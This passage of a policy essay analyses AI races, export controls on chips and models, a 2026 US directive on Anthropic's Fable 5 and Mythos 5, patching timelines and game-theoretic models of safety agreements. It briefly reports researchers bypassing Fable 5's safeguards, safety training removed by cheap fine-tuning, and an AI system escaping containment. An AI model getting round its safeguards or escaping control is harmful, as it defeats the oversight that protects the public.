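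The four premises do not justify this excuse. When a capability first appears, only its creator has it, so the leader is then also the least cautious developer. The premises also suggest that a country's own rules may not be enough to protect it, but those rules can still help. Rules that prevented an accident at an American company would make Americans safer even if Chinese companies ignored them.

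Rogoff argues against racing because capabilities spread. If China can eventually imitate or steal every major American breakthrough, moving faster gives the United States only a temporary lead, and each advance later becomes available to people the United States would rather keep it from.

A better case for staying ahead is that if a careful leader slows down alone, a less careful competitor may reach the next dangerous capability first, and the earliest accidents with it would then happen at that competitor. How likely this is depends partly on how much the followers rely on the leader.

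Suppose followers are six months behind, and the leader delays its next model by three months. If the followers depend on distilling that model, they will also reach its level three months later. If they work independently, they will reach it on the original date, and the lead will shrink to three months. The evidence on distillation is disputed, so the outcome could fall anywhere between these cases. Either way, the leader has three more months to improve its containment before running the new model, and a competitor overtakes the leader only if the delay is longer than the lead.

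Leading developers can sometimes act alone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, as Mills reported. One company may be able to sustain a short pause by itself, but a long one would be much easier if the few competitors near the frontier paused too.

Leading and lagging developers both matter, but at different stages of a capability's spread. When a capability first appears, the main dangers are an accident at the leading developer, theft of its model weights, and deliberate use by a state that controls it. After the capability has spread, misuse through the model with the weakest safeguards becomes a larger concern. Governments face both problems at once because the leaders keep developing new capabilities while older ones spread. In late 2026, anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Claude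 Mythos 5, a closed model from June, while employees at the leading companies worried about much stronger models that the public had never seen.

Leaders can also help after a capability has spread. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because it has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a strong record in safety research. Releasing a safer American model would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could still download a less safe Chinese one. The methods used to make it safer would be more valuable if the United States shared them with China, as Hedlin suggests, and Chinese developers adopted them for later models.

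Different dangers therefore call for cooperation between different groups:

| Danger | How efforts combine | Relevant developers | Cooperation implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by outsiders | Close to weakest-link once capable weights are public; finding and fixing flaws is partly best-shot | Anyone able to publish or sell access to a capable model | Common standards for releasing models; sharing of flaws and fixes |
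| Biological misuse | Weakest-link for advice, limited by the difficulty of laboratory work | Anyone whose model gives substantial practical help | Shared laboratory trials of new models; common safeguards before release |
| Accidents and loss of control | Independent chances, which rise with capability; research into control is best-shot | Frontier developers first, including their unreleased models; followers later | Containment standards and limits on training among the leaders; shared safety research |
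| Deliberate use by a state | Mutual restraint | States, and the developers they control or can compel | Agreed limits on use, with consequences for breaking them |

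## What a country can do alone

A government can act against a dangerous capability without other countries' agreement. It can deny foreign developers and users the chips, models or weights they would need. It can also prepare at home, by patching software, stocking medicines and making other changes so that the capability does less damage once it spreads. The United States tried to deny foreign access to a closed model in June 2026 and to rented chips that November.

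### Chips

Chips are the easiest target for export controls because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) names essentially two, Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing. Export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones, as *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes.

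The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have also needed a licence to sell them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips, for example in a Malaysian data centre. A rule meant to close this gap has been in force since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

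Under the US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide, and also when an operator takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

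"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 990 × 16 = 15,840 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s.

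Leading developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so 760 would not help a competitor much. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Kimi K3.1 Pro's nearly three trillion weights, stored at four bits each, would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which is the memory of 19 H100s, plus a few more for working space. The rule can therefore slow down the Chinese companies that make open-weight models, but it barely affects the people who use them.

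### How much time chip controls buy

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A licensing rule might not cut off all of that computing, so this estimate is closer to the maximum delay than to the most likely one.

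Longer gaps between releases also increase the average capability lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier on release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model comes out, and averages five. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. The average would be higher still if the new models also came out further behind.

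The rule would delay attackers by less if other developers filled the gap left by Chinese open-weight models. It does not apply to American companies, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out in December. If Washington made Chinese open-weight models lag much further than that, attackers would switch to an American one, at least for general ability.

The rate at which training costs fall gives another estimate of how long losing compute delays a developer. If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls fifteenfold a year, a developer that loses half its compute reaches that capability about three months late (log 2 / log 15 = 0.26 years), and one that loses nine-tenths is about ten months late. If the cost falls only threefold a year, the delays are about eight months and two years. These estimates assume that the developer still learns of new methods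 as quickly as before.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that chip controls preserve a lead at all. They point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, which they suggest may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper and more self-sufficient technology. But the gap might have narrowed faster without controls, and Moonshot evidently still thinks it needs foreign chips.

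Neither the US nor the Chinese government has consistently tried to maximise or minimise China's supply of advanced chips. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, to steer demand towards domestic chips.

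### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

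More time might not have solved this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests to a model come from other software, such as a company's internal tools or autonomous agents. The developer may be unable to tell whether the employee behind a request is a foreign national.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

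Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive in this instance denied foreigners only what they could get from a Chinese company.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future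 models, and report malicious activity to the government.

The directive could not have kept the capability from foreigners for long. On 4 November, 145 days after the directive, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Even a permanent ban would have given the United States less than five months before anyone could download a comparable model, unless Moonshot needed access to Anthropic's models to build K3.1 Pro.

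A list of approved users is more practical than a ban by nationality because the developer has to check a few hundred organisations instead of hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was already distributing Mythos 5 this way, and DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. However, everyone else has to wait, including most of the people who could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

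### Whether access is an export

American export law covers "technology" as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to block chip sales, but that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis depends on what exactly counts as the export:

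- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.
- **The outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology if someone needed them to develop or use a controlled item. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.
- **Access to the running model.** The law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

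Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the third possibility and finds it weak. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

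The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, so access gives them the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from a compiled program, yet the rules expressly exclude compiled programs from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation has become routine and can transfer a lot of a model's ability. But the rules depend on whether the company has released its technology, and a distilled model has different weights from the company's model.

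The department also chose an odd provision. The rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the department restricted foreigners of every nationality. Tech Policy Press considers it more novel that the department applied rules written for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that people can use at any time.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on these grounds. The department's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for exports of the models, "including deemed export". The department withdrew this restriction without conceding that access falls outside the law.

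### Published weights

Once model weights are published, the main obstacle to controlling them is that a government can't find every copy, and a determined attacker needs only one. A government can order websites under its jurisdiction to remove a model, which would deter casual users. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified versions often pass through several countries. US export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation.

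*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a government might restrict its developer's access to training chips or to stronger models to distil. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both kinds of restriction are delaying GLM-5.5, Zhipu AI's next flagship model. American companies apply most of the limits on distillation themselves, by blocking suspicious customers.

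A government can require its country's developers to protect the weights of unpublished models from theft. This may be the most useful way for a country to deny others a capability by acting only within its borders, because a thief would gain the capability without the time it normally takes to catch up.

A government could also forbid its own developers to publish dangerous weights. In the United States, this would raise a constitutional question about free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme. The November chip rule also formally abolished the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

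An American ban on publishing model weights would currently achieve little, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would matter more if the chip rule worked well enough for American companies to take the lead in open weights.

### Whether restrictions push users elsewhere

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative can make people less safe. Users who lose access to a monitored service may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or foreign providers, where nobody checks what they are doing. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign companies.

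The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion outweighs the benefits of restrictions. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which is a lot for one criminal network but few compared with the number in a frontier training cluster. In a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but this is stronger evidence about workplace rules than about export controls.

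Graylin and Rosenwasser offer more direct examples from June. The day after Anthropic disabled its models, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. The companies may well have adapted their marketing to the news, but Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day. The examples show that competitors were ready to exploit the ban, but not how many customers switched.

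William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls as an under secretary of commerce, has seen similar disputes over night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that controlling too little lets adversaries obtain the technology, while controlling too much encourages other countries to develop their own. He thinks neither policy works and that innovating faster is better. That might preserve an American lead, but it would also make the next dangerous capability arrive sooner.

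Whether a ban backfires depends largely on how well the banned model's safeguards worked. If a closed model's safeguards stop 90 of 100 attackers, banning it makes matters worse when more than ten of the 100 then succeed with an unsupervised model. If the safeguards stop only 30, more than 70 would have to succeed elsewhere. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when the model is much more capable than the alternatives and its safeguards are poor. Fable 5 met the first condition but, according to Anthropic, not the second.

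Gomes accepts that anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, but notes that closed models can have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Even so, moving users from a hosted model to a downloaded one removes the controls that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists, such as limits on how much a customer can use.

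### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against relying on denying access in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As the cost of a capability falls, a government trying to stop its spread has to control more and more people who have less and less equipment. Toner proposes that society use the time before the capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", and it is much the same as what Heim and Pilz call the critical period.

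The argument counts against denial as a permanent solution, but it does not rule out temporary denial to lengthen the buffer, as long as someone uses the extra time.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort preparations by the stage at which they interrupt the harm. Some make a harmful use less likely, others stop the use from causing damage, and others limit the damage afterwards. For an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting the gangs behind such attacks, patching the hospital's software, and keeping backups so that doctors can keep working.

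This approach suits hacking unusually well because attackers and defenders use the same skill. If a frontier model can find a flaw in June, it can help the software's owner fix it before an open-weight model can find it in November. Defenders also have advantages over outsiders because they have their own source code and can use a model such as Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models' hacking abilities before release, which Graylin and Rosenwasser put at 30 days, and a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Early access lets defenders start before the public release, which lengthens the buffer without slowing any competitor.

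If an equally capable open-weight model comes out four to seven months later, how much defenders achieve depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose defenders take two months to find the flaws and write fixes, and the remaining machines then get the update at a steady rate. People would have two months to install the fixes if the open-weight model came out after four months, and five if it came out after seven.

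| Time for half the remaining machines to get the update | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 25% | 3% |
| Three months | 63% | 31% |

Phones and browsers that update themselves can do much better than the first row. The second row may be too optimistic for some factories and hospitals, which can't easily take equipment out of use. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

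Publishing a fix also creates a danger, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates as soon as they publish fixes, and they can't assume they are safe just because open-weight models still lag behind the frontier.

### What takes longer

Some defences take years to put in place. Old industrial equipment may never receive an update, and organisations often don't know which programs their systems contain. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected that vulnerable copies of Log4j, a widely used component that records what a program does, would remain in use for perhaps a decade.

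Biological defences mostly take longer to put in place than software fixes. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. A government can stockpile masks and improve ventilation before it knows which pathogen to expect, but doing this across a whole country takes more than a few months. It can more quickly require domestic DNA suppliers to screen orders, though a customer could still try a supplier abroad.

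The biology trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that governments still had time to prepare for misuse by novices, at least with mid-2025 models. They would have to use that time before there was a clear warning from a model. If they waited for the warning, a seven-month lag would give them less time than the vaccine took.

A country also has to use the buffer again after each jump in capability, because organisations keep writing new software and a stronger model may find flaws that its predecessor missed. If the country patches everything one model finds and then returns to its earlier security practices, it will be safer only for a short time.

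### How far this gets a country

Of the measures a country can take without foreign consent, denial and preparation protect it best against hacking by outsiders, and they work best together. Denial gives defenders extra months, but that time helps only if people install the updates.

Preparation also works against any attacker. Patching a power station's software makes it harder for both a foreign government and a criminal with a downloaded model to break in, whereas denying access to an American model does not stop a government that has its own.

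Neither approach does much about accidents at foreign developers. Chip controls may keep a developer from reaching the frontier for a while, and well-defended networks may stop some systems that escape, as Hugging Face eventually stopped OpenAI's. But no domestic law lets a government inspect a foreign developer's containment or halt its training runs. The capability lag doesn't protect against accidents with unreleased models either.

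Most countries also have fewer options than the United States, because they can't cut off the supply of advanced chips and have no frontier models whose weights they could protect. A country with a large market has some influence over companies that want to sell there. China, for example, requires a security assessment before a company offers an AI service to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. But such a rule doesn't stop an attacker who downloads a model's weights.

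Even preparation may depend on a foreign government. When the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, Project Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for access. A country whose defenders rely on another country's frontier model can suddenly lose part of its adaptation buffer.

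## What would bring reluctant states into an agreement

A government that wants foreign developers to train, test and contain their models more carefully needs the consent of those developers' governments, some of which will be reluctant. In the example of three states that share a weakest-link good, state C held the others back because it valued safety at only 2, while A valued it at 20. High costs have the same effect. A state that valued safety as much as A, but faced ten times the cost, would stop at the same effort as C, 0.69. Such a state might have few safety researchers, so its developers would have to give up a lot of other work to meet a common standard.

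A state may also prefer low caution because caution slows it down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability times a coefficient of rivalry. Suppose two states each have a capability of 10 and the coefficient is 1. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the paused state's security falls from 0 to −2, although its own capability hasn't changed. Both therefore keep advancing, with less caution than would be best for them jointly. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster.

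### Races

Several later models build on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which does include disaster:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
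- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s* and have equal chances of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

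*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. It would then expect to get *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for losing, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

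Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

More competitors raise the risk in every row, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

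Information raises the risk when it shows a leader that a rival is close, because the leader could then lose its lead by being cautious. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can also lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

The percentages describe a race with one finish line, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. They are not forecasts, because in reality those who fall behind can also have accidents.

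### Whether a bigger danger stops the race

One might hope that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In Tan's model, either of two states can deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all the intellectual work people can. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

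leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state faces the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so the size of *D* doesn't affect its choice. It prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

For example, let *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *D* = 200 and *S* = 0. A state would rather lead than follow once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40. Doubling *D* to 400 would raise the upper threshold to 112.5 and leave the lower one unchanged.

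A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to lead. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × *D*, where *D* is the harm it would suffer in a disaster. The more it fears a disaster, the more it wants to be first, and its rival may reason the same way.

These results depend on the assumption that someone will deploy. In the example with *V* = 50, both states would be better off if neither did, since each would then get 0. Tan rules this out by supposing that the race is already under way and that a state which holds back does not make its rival's system safer. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

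Whether a state joins also depends on how much the loser of a race keeps. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, while racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that raced alone and was certain to win would expect 0.85. Pausing together is therefore better for both whenever *W* is below 0.3. Tan's example corresponds to a *W* close to 1.

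Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed. The risk of a shared disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. In one possible pattern, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. According to a summary of the results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Greater danger restrains the firms in this model, contrary to Tan's result.

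The behavioural evidence is less encouraging. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. Their position in the race and their opponent's moves predicted their choices, but their measured attitudes to risk did not. Tan's cancellation cannot explain this, because the participants bore the risk privately, so people may race for reasons that neither model includes.

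*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. The hardest state to persuade is likely to be one that is both capable and very hostile.

If states race because losing is so bad, one remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example with *D* = 200, Tan's formula sets the loser's share at 44%. With that share, a state would deploy only when the two states together expected to gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a similar promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If each team pledges half of any prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own success, the effective enmity halves. With two teams and public capabilities, the risk then falls from 67% to 42%. The pledge could be written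 to take effect only once every team had signed, so that no team was bound alone. But the winner might be powerful enough to ignore the pledge.

### Paying for a higher standard

A payment in return for greater caution now is easier to trust than a share of a future prize. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) studies when such payments can make an agreement stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

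Identical states don't need an agreement, as long as they settle on the best equilibrium. If states differ and cannot pay one another, no agreement that raises the level of safety is stable, because it would have to include the least willing state, which does better outside it.

State C, for example, loses 0.86 when effort rises from 0.69 to the joint optimum of 2.37, while A gains 6.45 and B gains 2.39. Without a transfer, C leaves and effort falls back to 0.69. A and B can afford to pay C anything from 0.86 up to their combined gain of 8.84. If they paid 1, C would gain 0.14 from the agreement, and A and B would keep 7.84 between them.

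Caparrós and Finus prove that, with transfers, unequal states always have at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves every state better off than with no agreement. A stable agreement can include all the states only if their total payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving while the others carried on without it. Otherwise, there won't be enough money to keep everyone in.

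| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in the agreement, before transfers | 15.76 | 6.70 | −0.55 | 21.90 |
| Payoff to each state if it alone left | 14.87 | 6.70 | 0.31 | 21.88 |

The agreement passes by only 0.02. If A left, B and C would settle on an effort level of 1.79, so A gains 0.88 by staying. If B left, the level would fall only to 2.30, because A and C would still want a high standard. B therefore has almost nothing to lose by leaving, so A has to pay nearly all of C's 0.86.

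If A valued safety at 18 instead of 20, an agreement among all three would fail the test. A and C could still make a stable agreement at 2.30, and B would match that level without paying. So even though the weakest-link rule prevents states from free-riding on effort, a state can still free-ride on the payments that persuade another state to make an effort.

Transfers generally work best when most states are only a little less willing than the agreement requires and one is much keener. Caparrós and Finus give an example with four states that value the shared good at 4, 5, 5 and 10. The first three can't sustain an agreement even with transfers, but all four can, because the keenest state can pay the others. This result is unusually hopeful for the total-effort rule, under which agreements tend to be small.

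Caparrós and Finus (2020) point out in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* that the kinds of inequality that make agreements stable usually go with low gains from cooperation. If the least willing state is only slightly behind the others, paying it to join is cheap but doesn't raise the standard much. An agreement is much more valuable when one state is extremely reluctant, but it is also much harder to pay for.

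The model also assumes that everyone knows how much each state values safety. In practice, a state that expects payment for joining has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

### What people and governments have done

Experiments show how people behave when their shared safety depends on the least willing participant. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) compared the weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot rules. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. The results strongly confirmed this when participants took turns, but participants who chose simultaneously made only some progress towards the best outcome.

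People often don't know how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of this uncertainty on 580 university students in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, not counting a small return that everyone received on each token contributed.

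In half of the six treatments, every member had to reach the threshold. In the other half, only the group's total counted. The students either knew the threshold exactly or knew only a narrow or wide range in which it lay. Before the main round, they told one another what they intended to contribute, but these pledges were not binding. The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

| What had to reach the threshold | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
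|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest contribution | 90% (15 tokens) | 46% (14 to 16) | 15% (10 to 20) |
| The group's total | 60% (150 tokens) | 74% (140 to 160) | 50% (100 to 200) |

Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty greatly harmed groups' results without lowering the average contribution. With the wide range, 5% of students contributed nothing. That is enough to affect many groups, because a random group of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Under the total-effort rule, others could make up for a low contributor, and the differences between the three treatments were not statistically significant.

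Pledges helped a lot, even though nobody had to keep them. In an earlier round without pledges, the chance of success under the weakest-link rule was 30% when the threshold was known and 2% when it could fall anywhere in the wide range.

The samples were small, with eight or ten groups per treatment, and earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg had found that uncertainty also did serious harm under the total-effort rule. The students also all had the same costs and benefits, so none had to be paid to cooperate. Still, the results suggest that a declaration in which governments promise to be "responsible" will achieve less than one that specifies, for example, which containment tests a developer must pass. Governments can agree on a definite standard even though nobody knows exactly how much containment is enough for the strongest models.

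Paying for the least able states can be difficult even when the return is very large. The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed for lack of money, although the annual gain of $1.35 billion is worth $45 billion at a discount rate of 3%, or 450 times the extra cost of eradication. Every rich country was in B's position, since it would have benefited just as much if another had paid.

### Penalties

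Penalties are an alternative to payments, but their design matters. Varian compares two kinds of legal liability. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm from a failure however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a court sets a standard of care, and a party pays only if it falls short of that standard.

If strict liability makes one party compensate the other in full for any failure, the other has nothing to lose and stops making an effort. This can still work under the total-effort rule, where safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, if the party that pays can do all the work more cheaply. It fails under the weakest-link rule, where safety depends on whoever makes the least effort.

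Fault-based liability gives each party a reason to keep up its effort. Suppose the court sets the standard at the joint optimum, *x*\*, and party 2 meets it. Party 1 gains nothing by exceeding the standard. If it falls short, it has to cover party 2's losses as well as its own, so one more unit of effort is worth (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*) to it. This value equals *c*₁ + *c*₂ at the joint optimum and is larger below it. Since a unit of effort costs party 1 only *c*₁, party 1 does best by meeting the standard.

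In the three-state example, the standard would be an effort of 2.37. If C made an effort of only 0.69, the system would fail half the time, and C would owe A and B 30 for each failure, or 15 on average. C would rather meet the standard, which gives it a payoff of −0.55, but it would do better still by rejecting the court's authority and keeping its 0.31. A government can impose liability on companies at home, but a sovereign state has to accept it, so a penalty between states may need to be combined with a payment.

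Tan's proposal for AGI also penalises conduct instead of harm. Developers would deposit money before deploying a system and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This avoids having to collect damages after a catastrophe. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of 2*D*, which Tan accepts is impossible if *D* is the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

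### Technology as payment

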